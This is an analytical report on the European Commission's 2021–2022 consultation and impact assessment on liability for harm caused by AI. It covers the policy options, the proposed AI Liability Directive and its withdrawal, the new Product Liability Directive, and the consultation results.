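# The European Commission's 2021–2022 consultation and impact assessment on AI liability

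## Why the Commission examined liability for harm caused by AI

Between June 2021 and September 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, examined whether people harmed by artificial intelligence (AI) could still win compensation under existing law. It published a short paper on the problem, held a public consultation, commissioned legal, economic and behavioural studies, and compared possible measures in an impact assessment. This work led to the AI Liability Directive, a proposal of 28 September 2022 that would have made some claims easier to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

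In its February 2020 White Paper on AI, the Commission had said that victims of AI systems should have the same level of protection as victims of other technologies. It was not trying to make compensation more generous in general, so the starting point is what the victim of an ordinary accident can claim.

### Three routes to compensation

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) illustrates liability law with a traffic accident. The injured person may have simultaneous claims against the driver whose fault caused the accident, the vehicle's owner, and, if the car had a defect, the manufacturer. None of these claims requires the victim to have a contract with the liable party.

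The claim against the driver falls under fault-based liability. The driver owes compensation only if the victim proves damage, wrongful conduct by the driver and a causal link between the two. Private persons, companies and public bodies can all bring fault-based claims against any wrongdoer, including a manufacturer, a service provider or a private individual. These claims also cover the widest range of harm, which can include injury, damaged property, lost profit, lost data, pain and suffering, and discrimination, depending on the country. The difficulty is the burden of proof, the rule that decides which party must prove a fact and loses if it stays unproved. The victim normally bears this burden for all three elements, although courts in a few member states presume fault once the victim has proved the damage and the causal link.

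The victim can claim against the owner under strict liability, which does not depend on fault. The victim only has to show that the risk assigned to the owner materialised, which here means that the vehicle had a part in the accident. National laws impose strict liability on the owners or operators of particular technologies, such as cars, aircraft and nuclear power plants, and some countries also impose it for dangerous activities or objects more generally. The usual justification is that those held liable benefit from exposing the public to a risk. The damage covered varies by country but typically includes harm to life, health and property.

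The claim against the manufacturer comes from EU law. The Product Liability Directive (PLD) makes producers liable for defective products without fault, and the version in force during the consultation dated from 1985. A victim had to prove the damage, the defect (meaning that the product was less safe than the public may expect) and the causal link, but did not have to explain how the defect arose. Only natural persons could claim, and only for death, personal injury or damage of more than EUR 500 to consumer property. A shopkeeper whose stock the car destroyed had to claim under national law instead. The producer's liability ended ten years after the product went into circulation.

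If software drives the car, the claim against the owner is almost unaffected, because nobody has to explain why the car moved as it did, but the claim against the driver may fail for lack of a wrongful act. Outside established fields such as motor vehicles, however, the victim could not count on strict liability. The European Commission's *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and circular economy*, the inception impact assessment that opened the process in June 2021, described it as uncertain whether and how far national strict liability rules would apply to AI.

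### How AI gets in the way of proof

A victim who brings a fault claim has to identify a person, an act or omission by that person that fell short of the required care, and a causal link between that conduct and the damage. The Commission listed the properties of AI systems that make these steps difficult: autonomy, opacity, complexity, continuous adaptation and unpredictability.

When a person carelessly steers a machine into a passer-by, the careless act is also the movement that causes the harm. But if an autonomous system chose the movement, the victim has to show that whoever designed, updated, installed or supervised it was careless earlier. More people might be responsible when the system is complex, since several firms may have supplied the parts. If the system is also opaque, and nobody can reconstruct why it produced its output, it is hard to show that more careful conduct would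 have prevented the harm. A system that keeps learning while in use may also no longer behave as it did when its developer tested it.

The European Commission illustrated these difficulties with a hypothetical cleaning robot. A company runs a fleet of these robots in a city, and one employee supervises them remotely. A robot fails to recognise a colourful baby stroller in front of a similarly patterned advertising banner and drives into it. The collision injures the baby and damages the stroller, and the father suffers psychological trauma from seeing it. The cause might be an error in the robot's perception system or a missing software update, which either the supplier failed to provide or the cleaning company failed to install. The employee may not have monitored the fleet properly, perhaps because the interface malfunctioned, or a third party may have attacked the sensors.

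To win against the cleaning company, the family has to find out what the company or its employee did wrong, but other people hold most of the relevant information. The AI Act, then still a proposal (it is the EU's regulation on safety and fundamental rights in AI), required documentation and logs for high-risk AI systems but gave victims no right to see them. Even if the family proves a fault, it must also show that the fault caused the collision. An expert with access to the logs might rule out an attack on the sensors and suspect a connection between a failed detection and the decision to keep moving. The Commission thought that even this expert probably could not infer a clear causal link between any specific input and the collision.

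In a product liability claim, the family would not have to prove fault, but the 1985 directive limited such claims. Producers were not liable for defects that emerged after the product went into circulation, for example through a software module that the user downloaded later, and victims could not bring claims against software producers. The directive also did not cover claims against the cleaning company or compensation for the father's trauma. The European Commission had noted that it was unclear whether an unpredictable harmful output from a system that learns in use counted as a "defect". Even if it did, the producer could invoke the development risk defence, which exempts producers from liability for defects that could not have been discovered when the product went into circulation.

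Not all software raises these problems. The Commission excluded rule-based programs, which execute instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. It also excluded cases in which a human acts on an AI system's advice, such as a physician who decides on treatment after reading a suggested diagnosis, because the victim can point to a human decision. The second exclusion seems hasty, since a physician who follows a usually reliable system may well have met the standard of care. The patient would then know who made the decision but be unable to show that the physician was at fault, and would again have to look for a wrongdoer further up the chain.

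### The problems and the evidence for them

Legal uncertainty was one of three problems that the Commission derived from these difficulties of proof. A judge in the robot case could leave the burden of proof on the family, who would then very probably lose, or lighten it to reach a fair result. Neither the family nor the company could know in advance which the judge would do. The Commission relied on a comparative study by Ernst Karner, Bernhard Koch and Mark Geistfeld (2020), who found that member states already distributed the burden of proof in very different ways. It also pointed to an economic study by the consultancy Deloitte (2021), in which legal experts gave wide ranges when asked what an AI claim would cost. The Commission reasonably took these wide ranges as a sign of uncertainty, although some of the spread may reflect differences between cases.

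The second problem was that national liability rules differed. By default, the law of the country where the damage occurs governs a claim, so a company that operates the same robot in several member states can face different liability for the same kind of accident. The European Commission acknowledged that this is also true of traditional products, since the EU has never harmonised general liability law. But several governments were considering AI-specific liability rules, and the Commission expected at least some of them to adopt them, which would widen the differences. The Commission argued for dealing with AI alone because of AI's expected importance for economic growth and because it saw no prospect of harmonising liability law as a whole.

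The third problem was uncompensated victims. Judging by Deloitte's figures, AI would often more than double what a claimant pays for legal and technical expertise. For Austria, the estimated increase in lawyers' fees ranged from about EUR 6,500 to about EUR 58,000. These estimates were for cases that had not yet happened, but if they are roughly right, many victims with modest losses would have no reason to sue.

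The Commission connected this lack of compensation to distrust. In a behavioural study for the impact assessment, the research firm Kantar (2021) found that people trusted AI applications less, partly because they thought compensation less likely if something went wrong. Low trust and low expectations of compensation correlated with less willingness to use such products. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, the most common worry about AI, shared by 43% of respondents, was that it might be unclear who is responsible. But a correlation does not establish that better liability rules would increase uptake, and the Commission recognised that other factors, such as the perceived risk of accidents, also significantly affected trust.

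The main evidence from businesses was a representative survey of European companies by the polling firm Ipsos in 2020. Among companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, 43% named liability as an obstacle, more than named any other external obstacle. The survey shows that liability mattered to companies, but it is much weaker evidence about the remedy. Companies that worry about liability may want clearer rules or less liability, and making claims easier for victims would satisfy only those that want clearer rules.

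The Commission admitted that these problems had not yet arisen in any court case, and explained that the AI systems in question were mostly not yet on the market. For the same reason, it could not quantify the scale of the problem beyond rough estimates of the share of the AI market affected. The explanation is plausible, but the absence of cases is equally compatible with a future in which courts adapt the existing rules well enough. The Commission argued that waiting to find out would itself slow the adoption of AI. Its case therefore depends more on the evidence about trust and business confidence than on the evidence about the law.

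### One consultation, two impact assessments

The Directorate-General for Internal Market, Industry, Entrepreneurship and SMEs (DG GROW) led the work on the PLD, and the Directorate-General for Justice and Consumers (DG JUST) led the work on other liability rules for AI. They shared one inception document and one public consultation, then wrote separate impact assessments.

The European Commission gave two main reasons for separating the revision of the Product Liability Directive (PLD) from its measures on national liability rules. First, product claims and national claims differ in who pays, who can claim and for what damage. Second, the problems had different causes. The PLD suited digital products poorly in general, and victims also struggled to prove defects in other complex products, including pharmaceuticals, so its revision had to be technology-neutral. National liability rules were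 adequate for ordinary digital technology and caused difficulty only with certain kinds of AI, which called for narrower measures. This reasoning is largely sound, but the separation also allowed the EU's legislators to adopt one half of the package and drop the other, which is what happened.

The table gives the main dates. The consultation dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*, and the dates for the new PLD come from EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

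| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | A Commission expert group reports on liability for AI and other new technologies |
| 19 February 2020 | The Commission publishes its White Paper on AI and a report on safety and liability |
| 20 October 2020 | The European Parliament asks the Commission to propose a civil liability regime for AI |
| 30 June 2021 | The Commission publishes the joint inception impact assessment |
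| 18 October 2021 to 10 January 2022 | The public consultation runs |
| 28 September 2022 | The Commission proposes the AI Liability Directive and a new PLD |
| 23 October 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the new PLD, Directive 2024/2853, which enters into force on 8 December |
| 11 February 2025 | The Commission announces that it intends to withdraw the AI Liability Directive |
| 16 July 2025 | The Commission approves the withdrawal |
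| 6 October 2025 | The Official Journal carries the notice of withdrawal |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for member states to put the new PLD into national law |

### The withdrawal and the new Product Liability Directive

The last two withdrawal dates come from the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), a notice in the Official Journal that refers to the February work programme for the reasons. The programme's annex, the European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), lists the reason for the AI Liability Directive as "No foreseeable agreement" and adds that the Commission will assess whether to table another proposal or choose another approach. The Commission describes many other abandoned proposals in the list as obsolete, but it does not use that word for the directive, and it did not retract its 2022 analysis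 of the problem.

Other explanations have circulated. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed the AI summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation, but adds that the proposal's prospects had already looked poor. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, Poland still wanted to continue the work during its Council presidency in the first half of 2025. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules. Her argument is awkward because the proposal was partly meant to reduce fragmentation.

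The new PLD fills several of the gaps in the robot example. It treats software, including AI, as a product, removes the EUR 500 threshold, and counts medically recognised psychological injury as damage. Courts can order disclosure of evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. However, the claim against the cleaning company for poor supervision still depends on national law.

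Member states have been slow to prepare. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. The German Bundestag passed its law in the second week of October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Some differences may also persist among countries that act on time. The directive is a full harmonisation measure, so member states generally may not adopt stricter or more lenient rules, yet Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had drafted less demanding conditions for the presumptions.

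The argument over the withdrawn proposal has resumed. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new AI liability rules, while centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Virkkunen has likewise maintained that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous AI agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). In 2022 the European Commission had treated safety and liability as separate tasks, because safety rules reduce the risk of harm but do not compensate the person who suffers it.

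## The options and how each would have worked

For harm not covered by the PLD, the Commission started with eight possible measures and ended with three options. The inception impact assessment listed four forms of strict liability for the operator or user of an AI system and four ways of easing the victim's burden of proof. The Commission allowed for combining one form of strict liability with one or more of the measures on proof. Two of the eight measures came from the European Parliament, which had already drafted its own law.

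### Parliament's model

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is a resolution with a complete draft regulation attached. It concentrates on operators because Parliament thought an operator controls the risk of an AI system much as an owner controls the risk of a car, and is often the first person a victim can identify.

Under the draft, operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, even if they showed they had been careful, and would have to carry insurance. An annex would list all the high-risk systems. Parliament wrote the draft before the Commission had proposed the AI Act, and it defined a high-risk system differently, as an autonomous system with a significant potential to cause harm at random, beyond what people can reasonably expect. The draft would also cap compensation at EUR 2 million for death or injury and EUR 1 million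 for property damage and certain immaterial harm. Several victims of one accident would have to share those sums.

Operators of all other AI systems would be liable only if they were at fault, but they would have to prove that they were not. An operator could do this by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. If the cleaning robot that hit the baby stroller fell into this group, the cleaning company would have to produce evidence on each of these points, and the family would not have to find out what the company had done wrong.

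### From eight measures to three options

The table shows what became of each measure in the inception document.

| No. | Measure in the inception document | Outcome in the impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.c(i) | Recommendation to introduce strict liability for operators of AI that endangers the public, possibly with compulsory insurance | Non-binding version of option 2, which the Commission dropped |
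| 1.c(ii) | Binding rules with the same content | Strict liability part of option 2 |
| 1.c(iii) | Broader binding rules that also cover matters such as limitation periods and joint liability, as Parliament wanted | Option 2 leaves these matters to national law |
| 1.c(iv) | Strict liability for operators of all AI | Rejected at an early stage |
| 2.2.a | Recommendation to adapt the burden of proof | Non-binding version of option 1, which the Commission dropped |
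| 2.2.b | Binding rules that ease or reverse the burden of proof after a breach of AI safety duties | Part of option 1, as a rebuttable presumption |
| 2.2.c | Binding rules for cases where the victim would have to explain an opaque system | Part of option 1, as a rebuttable presumption |
| 2.2.d | Reversed burden of proof for fault in lower-risk AI, with harmonised types of damage, limitation periods and joint liability, as Parliament wanted | Rejected in favour of presumptions |

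None of the eight measures gave victims a right to see records. The inception document proposed such a right only for claims against producers under the PLD. The Commission later added this right to option 1, noting that EU competition and intellectual property law already had similar rules.

Option 1 was a late addition. Deloitte's economic study had modelled only packages that combined an easier burden of proof with strict liability. The European Commission later separated the two, and attributed the change to the study's conclusions, the public consultation and discussions with stakeholders.

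### Option 1: easing the burden of proof

Option 1 had three measures, none of which would change the meaning of fault or causation in national law. Suppose the family in the robot case sues the cleaning company, which the AI Act proposal would call the "user" of the robot's AI systems.

The family would first ask the company for the information that the AI Act requires it to record or document. For example, the instructions for use might require human oversight or limit where and in what weather the robot may operate, and the family could compare them with what the company did. A court could order safeguards for trade secrets and other confidential material. If the company refused to disclose the information, the court would presume the facts that the information might have proved. In the European Commission's example, the family wants the robot's data in order to show that its sensors were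 dirty, the company withholds the data, and the court presumes that the sensors were dirty. The company could rebut this presumption by showing that they were clean, or it could show that dirty sensors had nothing to do with the collision.

The family would therefore benefit if the company refused to disclose the records, but not if nobody had recorded the state of the sensors, because the company would then have nothing to withhold. The measure covers only high-risk AI systems, because the AI Act requires these records only for them. The Commission assumed that the cleaning robot was high-risk. If it was not, the family would have no right to its records under option 1.

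If the records showed that the company ran the robot in poor light, or on uneven ground with many passers-by, although the instructions ruled this out, the family would have proved a breach of the AI Act. Under the measure on causation, the court would then presume that the breach caused the damage. The company would have to prove otherwise, for instance by showing that someone had pushed the robot. It could also escape liability by showing that it had taken all reasonable care.

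The Commission acknowledged three gaps in this presumption. Without records, the family may be unable to prove a breach. The presumption would not apply to AI systems outside the high-risk rules, such as the Commission's example of autonomous drones, which can hurt people. It would also apply only if the rule that the defendant broke was meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, so a victim of discrimination would gain nothing by proving a breach of a rule against physical injury.

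The last measure was for victims who can prove carelessness but cannot explain how it led to the accident. Suppose the employee supervising the robot ignored a distress signal, but the family cannot tell whether that or something else, such as a missing update, made the robot drive on. The family would only have to show that it was sufficiently plausible that the employee's inaction led to the harmful output. The court could then presume that it did, without an explanation of how the system worked internally. The company could respond by proving another cause or showing that it had acted diligently.

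This relief would apply to all AI systems, whatever their risk, so it would cover some cases that the other two measures miss. But if the system was not high-risk, the family would have to prove the careless act without the disclosure rule.

Option 1 also does not help a victim if nobody was at fault. The company may have followed the instructions, installed every update and supervised the robot properly, and the robot may still have mistaken the stroller for part of the banner behind it. The family would then have no fault-based claim against the company, however easy the proof. A person who steered an ordinary sweeping machine into a stroller in plain view would probably have been negligent. Option 1 would therefore not give the robot's victim the equal protection the Commission wanted, because easier proof does not help when nobody was negligent. This seems to be the best argument for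 adding strict liability.

### Option 2: strict liability for some uses of AI

Option 2 combined the three measures on proof with strict liability for professional operators of certain highly autonomous AI systems. If the cleaning robot was one of these systems, the family would only have to show that it had hit the stroller. The company could rely on a few harmonised defences, such as force majeure or the victim's own fault, and national law would govern the rest.

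The European Commission would list the relevant products and services in an annex and could update it as technology changed. A use of AI would qualify only if it could cause frequent or severe harm, particularly to life, health or property, and was likely to expose the public or unwitting third parties to that risk. Autonomous vehicles and drones might qualify, but a stationary robot in a closed-off area probably would not. The Commission did not say whether cleaning robots would qualify. They move among people who have not agreed to the risk, but they are presumably less dangerous than cars.

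Consumers would be exempt because they typically have little influence over how a highly autonomous system behaves. The Commission also expected existing national rules to nearly always cover the relevant consumer products, such as autonomous cars. Parliament's draft did not exempt consumers. It also covered "backend" operators, who continuously define a system's features and supply data and support, unless the PLD already applied to them.

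Option 2 could also have included compulsory insurance. The family could then claim directly from the cleaning company's insurer, even if the company went bankrupt. After paying, the insurer could recover the money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer if the robot was defective. Existing insurance duties, such as those for cars and for drones above 20 kg, would continue to apply, so operators already covered by them would not need a second policy.

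The Commission doubted that it could yet describe the relevant technologies in the annex precisely enough for businesses to know whether they were covered, which matters particularly if insurance is compulsory. It also could not tell whether option 1 would leave a gap that strict liability needed to fill.

### Option 3: eased proof now, a review later

Option 3 postponed that decision. The EU would adopt the measures in option 1 and later review whether to add strict liability and compulsory insurance. The European Commission wanted the review to consider:

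- how far AI systems that are autonomous, opaque, adaptive and hard to predict had reached the market;
- whether these products and services could harm the life, health or property of the general public;
- how often AI systems caused accidents, especially ones that injured unwitting third parties;
- which gaps in liability remained despite the easier proof.

By then, insurers would also have more of the accident data they had said they lacked. Option 1 would receive a routine evaluation anyway, but the Commission said the review under option 3 would differ by considering new measures as well as assessing existing ones. Until the review, victims and businesses would be in the same position under option 3 as under option 1. The difference between the two options was mostly political, because the review would not commit the Commission to strict liability, and the Commission could have proposed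 it later without a review clause.

### What the Commission rejected

The Commission wanted victims of AI to have the same protection as other victims, but no more, and it rejected several measures partly because they would have treated victims of AI better. One was strict liability for all AI. The Commission thought this would also impose high costs on companies and discourage investment, and it was unsure whether insurers could cover such a wide range of risks.

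The Commission also decided against harmonising the types of damage that victims can claim for. Parliament had asked it to examine immaterial harm, and it found that national laws differed widely for reasons unrelated to AI. An AI-specific rule could have let a father claim for the trauma of seeing a robot injure his child, but not for the trauma of seeing a van do the same. Under all three options, whether he could claim would still depend on national law.

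The third rejected measure was Parliament's reversal of the burden of proof. It would have required the cleaning company to disprove a condition of liability from the outset, whereas a rebuttable presumption would require this only after the family had established certain other facts. The Commission preferred presumptions because they preserve the principle that claimants prove their own case, and because it doubted that member states would accept a reversal, which most business respondents opposed. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496* (2022) calls presumptions the "least interventionist tool" and warns that a reversal could hamper innovation by exposing companies to greater liability. The Commission also rejected irrebuttable presumptions, which the defendant cannot disprove, as even more intrusive.

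Once a presumption applies, though, it may differ little from a reversal of the burden of proof. The Commission recognised that a small company using an AI system might not understand it in depth, but would still be better placed than the victim to find the cause. If neither side can explain the robot's behaviour, the company loses on that point under either rule, so the practical difference is how much the family has to prove first.

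By its own account of option 2, the Commission also applied the upper limit unevenly. Strict liability would favour people harmed by an AI-driven machine over people harmed by a conventional machine doing the same job, wherever national law required proof of fault for the conventional one. The Commission noted this inconsistency but still assessed option 2 in full.

### Minimum harmonisation and the choice of a directive

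All three options would have set a minimum level of protection for victims. Member states could have kept a general reversal of the burden of proof, or strict liability for dangerous activities, and applied it to AI. Full harmonisation could have forced some of them to reduce the protection that victims already had, and the European Commission expected governments to oppose it strongly. The Commission admitted that minimum harmonisation "does not create an entirely level playing field" for businesses.

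This was a considerable concession, since differences between national rules were one of the three problems the Commission had set out to solve. A company with robots in several countries could rely on a common minimum but would still have to check each country for stricter rules, including new ones written for AI. Virkkunen's later complaint about fragmentation is partly justified here, although the differences are at least as large without a directive.

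The Commission added that Parliament had also "ultimately opted for a minimum harmonisation approach". This is hard to reconcile with the resolution, in which Parliament stated that a digital single market "requires full harmonisation by means of a Regulation". Its draft would also override national rules that classified AI systems differently for strict liability. The Commission's description fits only the draft's treatment of lower-risk systems, for which a recital leaves room for stricter national laws, and national law would decide the amount of compensation and the time limits.

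The Commission compared two legal forms, a directive and a non-binding recommendation. It expected few governments to follow a recommendation consistently, because private law rests on long national traditions that they are reluctant to change. A directive would bind governments to a result but let them fit the rules into their own civil procedure. Parliament's preferred instrument, a regulation, would have applied directly and left less room for national adaptation.

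### How option 3 became the proposal

The Commission chose option 3, and the resulting legal text is in its *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence* (2022). Article 1(4) provides for minimum harmonisation by letting member states "adopt or maintain" rules that make it easier for claimants to substantiate a claim, if those rules are compatible with EU law. Articles 3 and 4 contain the measures on proof, and Article 5 the review.

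Article 3 allows courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under option 1, a company's failure to disclose information would have been enough to trigger a presumption. Under Article 3, the presumption arises only if a defendant in a claim for damages disobeys a court order. A family that had not yet sued would first have to ask the company for the evidence. If the company refused, the family would have to give the court enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate.

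In other respects Article 3 goes further than option 1. Courts can order disclosure from providers and users that are not defendants, so a family suing the cleaning company might obtain evidence from the provider of the robot's AI system. When a defendant disobeys an order, the court presumes a breach of the relevant duty of care, whereas option 1 would have presumed only the underlying facts. The defendant can rebut the presumption.

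Article 4 merges the other two measures into one presumption. A court must presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did, or failed to do, if three conditions hold:

1. The claimant has proved, or the court has presumed under Article 3, that the defendant breached a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred".
2. It is reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that this fault influenced the system's output or its failure to produce one.
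3. The claimant has proved that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

In option 1, a relevant breach of the AI Act was enough for the court to presume that the breach had caused the damage. Article 4 adds the test of reasonable likelihood and covers only the step from the fault to the output. The step from the output to the damage is easy to prove when a robot drives into a stroller, but it could be harder for a job applicant who has to show that an AI system's low ranking is why they were not hired. Article 4 is broader than option 1 in that the duty of care can come from any EU or national law. The presumption is also mandatory, because Article 4 uses "shall", although the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2022) says that a court "can presume" causation.

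Further limits depend on the defendant and the system:

- **Providers of high-risk systems:** Only listed breaches count, which concern training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and corrective action. The list does not include record-keeping, so a provider that kept no logs would not face the presumption for that reason alone.
- **High-risk systems generally:** The presumption does not apply if the defendant shows that the claimant has reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove causation.
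- **Other AI systems:** The presumption applies only if the court considers it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove causation.
- **Private users:** The presumption applies only if they materially interfered with the system's operation, or failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so.

The exception for accessible evidence benefits companies that keep good records and share them, but it also gives them another point to dispute in court. The condition for other AI systems is in tension with the impact assessment, in which the Commission said that victims should not have to show that a system had particular characteristics. A recital partly preserves that position by exempting claimants from explaining these characteristics, but the court must still find that proof is excessively difficult.

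Article 5 in the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* (2022) would have required the Commission to report on whether strict liability would be appropriate for operators of certain AI systems and whether they need insurance, and to add a legislative proposal "where appropriate". The article mentions the effect on the uptake of AI, especially by small and medium-sized companies, but not the rate of accidents. The report would have been due no later than five years after the deadline for national implementation, which was two years after the directive's entry into force. Victims could therefore have waited up to seven years for the Commission's view on strict liability, and longer for any law that followed.

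## What the respondents said

The European Commission's public consultation ran from 18 October 2021 to 10 January 2022. It did not present option 3, which would make proof easier now and leave a decision on strict liability until years later, as a separate choice. The Commission explained that this option only combined parts of the others. The results therefore show what respondents thought of easier proof and of strict liability, but not whether they would accept postponing the decision on strict liability.

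### Who answered

The questionnaire had two sections, as shown in the copy completed by the trade association Finance Finland, *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Section I dealt with the PLD in general, and Section II with damage from AI under both the PLD and national law. Respondents could stop after Section I. The Commission received 291 responses to Section I and 233 to Section II.

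The 233 responses on AI came from 95 citizens, 63 business associations, 29 companies (nine of them small or medium-sized), 15 research institutions, 10 non-governmental organisations (NGOs), 7 consumer organisations, 5 national ministries, a trade union and 8 others. Citizens and businesses each made up about two-fifths of respondents and often disagreed, so overall percentages mean little without a breakdown by group. Germany accounted for 91 responses, Belgium for 39 and France for 20, though the Belgian figure includes associations with members elsewhere in the EU.

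The respondents were a self-selected group of people and organisations that knew about the consultation and cared about the subject, so the percentages cannot be generalised to EU citizens or European companies. Kantar's behavioural survey is better suited to generalising, since it used quota samples of at least 1,000 adults in each of eight countries. The consultation's counts also give a federation of many companies the same weight as one citizen. The consultation is more useful for showing which groups objected to which measures, and the 70 separate position papers help to explain why.

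### Whether AI makes claims harder to prove

The table shows how respondents answered the questions about problems and about making proof easier, based on the European Commission's counts. "Organisations" means consumer organisations, NGOs and research institutions. In the first three rows, it also includes national ministries. Totals vary because some respondents skipped questions.

| Statement or measure | Citizens for | Organisations for | Business for | Business against |
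|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims may struggle to prove fault, a defect or causation | 85 of 93 | All | 35 of 85 | 24 of 85 |
| It may be hard to link the damage to a person's conduct | 78 of 93 | 31 of 33 | 30 of 85 | 38 of 85 |
| Victims of AI may have less protection than other victims | 74 of 94 | 32 of 38 | 22 of 85 | 45 of 85 |
| Defendants should disclose technical information | 80 of 92 | 30 of 32 | 28 of 86 | 27 of 86 |
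| Courts should infer facts from a refusal to disclose | 77 of 92 | 21 of 31 | 19 of 86 | 54 of 86 |
| Courts should presume causation if a provider broke its safety duties | 82 of 91 | 26 of 32 | 26 of 86 | 36 of 86 |
| Courts should presume causation if a user broke its safety duties | 54 of 92 | 20 of 31 | 30 or 25 of 86 | 25 or 30 of 86 |
| Defendants should bear the burden of proving how an opaque system operated | 81 of 92 | 29 of 32 | 21 of 86 | 54 of 86 |

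More businesses agreed than disagreed that proof could be difficult, but most denied that victims of AI would be less protected as a result. These answers are compatible, since many businesses argued in their position papers that national courts could already ease the burden of proof where necessary.

The European Commission gave contradictory figures for how many businesses agreed that victims were less protected. In its problem analysis it wrote that "even a majority" agreed, and the short summary in its annex gives 45 of 85 in agreement and 22 against. The detailed summary a few pages later reverses these figures. The detailed summary must be right, because 45 businesses, 74 citizens and 32 organisations would make 151 respondents in agreement, and the Commission counted only 139 overall. The Commission therefore cited businesses in support of a claim that most of them had rejected.

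The short summary also swaps the two figures for citizens in the first two rows. It gives 78 of 93 for the difficulty of proof and 85 of 93 for the difficulty of linking damage to a person. But 167 of 227 respondents agreed that proof could be difficult, including 35 businesses. Only 49 respondents to that question were neither citizens nor businesses, so at least 83 citizens must have agreed, more than the 78 in the summary.

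The Commission also published a factual summary report on 6 April 2022. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's (2022) account of it does not resolve these contradictions and adds another. The firm wrote that about two-thirds of businesses agreed that it was difficult to link damage to a person, and that three-quarters expected extra costs if national rules diverged. The impact assessment gives those shares for all respondents, and 36% and 54% for businesses, so someone probably mistook the overall figures for the business ones.

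### Disclosure, presumptions and the burden of proof

Businesses were almost evenly divided on disclosure, but much more hostile to letting courts draw conclusions from a refusal to disclose. Some warned in their papers that disclosure could expose their intellectual property, while some respondents on the consumer side doubted that victims would understand the information.

The European Commission reports twice that 30 businesses favoured presuming causation against users of AI and 25 opposed it, and once reports the reverse. It gives no overall total for this question, so the figures cannot be checked as they can for the question on protection. The Commission used the favourable version to justify measures aimed at users as well as producers, but a difference of five respondents is weak evidence either way. Citizens were also less enthusiastic about this presumption than about the one against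 providers, perhaps because some expected to use AI systems themselves, though only 8 of 92 opposed it.

The Commission rejected Parliament's model partly on the grounds that businesses strongly opposed reversing the burden of proof. Its evidence was the 54 businesses in the last row. But the question covered only cases in which someone has to establish how a complex or opaque system operates, whereas Parliament wanted operators to disprove fault in general. Some of the 21 businesses in favour might well have opposed Parliament's wider rule, so the figure of 54 may understate the opposition to it.

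Elsewhere the Commission cites answers to what appears to be the same question as evidence that citizens supported the milder relief in option 1. A citizen who wanted to shift the burden of proof would probably also have accepted a presumption, but the question did not propose one. Business opposition alone cannot explain the Commission's choice, because exactly as many businesses, 54 of 86, opposed inferring facts from a refusal to disclose, and the Commission kept that measure in option 1.

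### Strict liability and the form of harmonisation

The Commission's question about strict liability covered only AI-enabled products and services that could seriously injure members of the public. Respondents could support minimum harmonisation, full harmonisation or both. Among businesses, 59 of 84 opposed minimum harmonisation and 12 supported it, while 35 opposed full harmonisation and 28 supported it. At least 16 businesses must therefore have accepted strict liability only if the rules were uniform.

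Businesses probably answered as they did because minimum harmonisation would still have left companies facing stricter rules in some countries. The European Commission linked their answers to this drawback.

Consumer organisations, by contrast, worried that victims might lose the protection of broader national rules. Six of the seven opposed full harmonisation and none supported it. The Commission implies in its main text that all seven supported minimum harmonisation, but the annex records four for and three against. The annex is more likely to be correct because it counts both sides. In the main text, the Commission may have mistaken the number of respondents for the number of supporters.

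Citizens preferred full harmonisation (68 of 88) to minimum harmonisation (47 of 88). Some may have taken "full" to mean fuller protection, which is not what the term means in EU law. NGOs and research institutions supported the two almost equally (19 of 26 for minimum, 18 of 26 for full).

Almost all business associations and companies opposed harmonised strict liability in their position papers. Some thought AI was no more dangerous than other technologies. Others thought that existing national rules were sufficient, or that it was too early to act because the risky uses did not yet exist. The few that could accept strict liability wanted it limited to a small number of high-risk uses, with restricted claims or clear exceptions.

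Smaller companies seem to have been more favourable to strict liability. Almost all of the nine that responded individually approved of it, and associations representing mainly small and medium-sized companies were evenly split. These numbers are very small, but they fit an argument made at a Commission webinar in June 2020. An organisation representing businesses, particularly smaller ones, said that companies also needed a reversed burden of proof because they too could suffer harm.

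Businesses were even less willing to let the EU decide which types of damage victims could claim for. Of 83 respondents, 52 opposed harmonised compensation for immaterial harm, such as pain or reputational damage, and 63 of 84 opposed it for lost data when there was no verifiable economic loss. Citizens, consumer organisations, NGOs and research institutions supported such rules.

### The arguments for and against new rules

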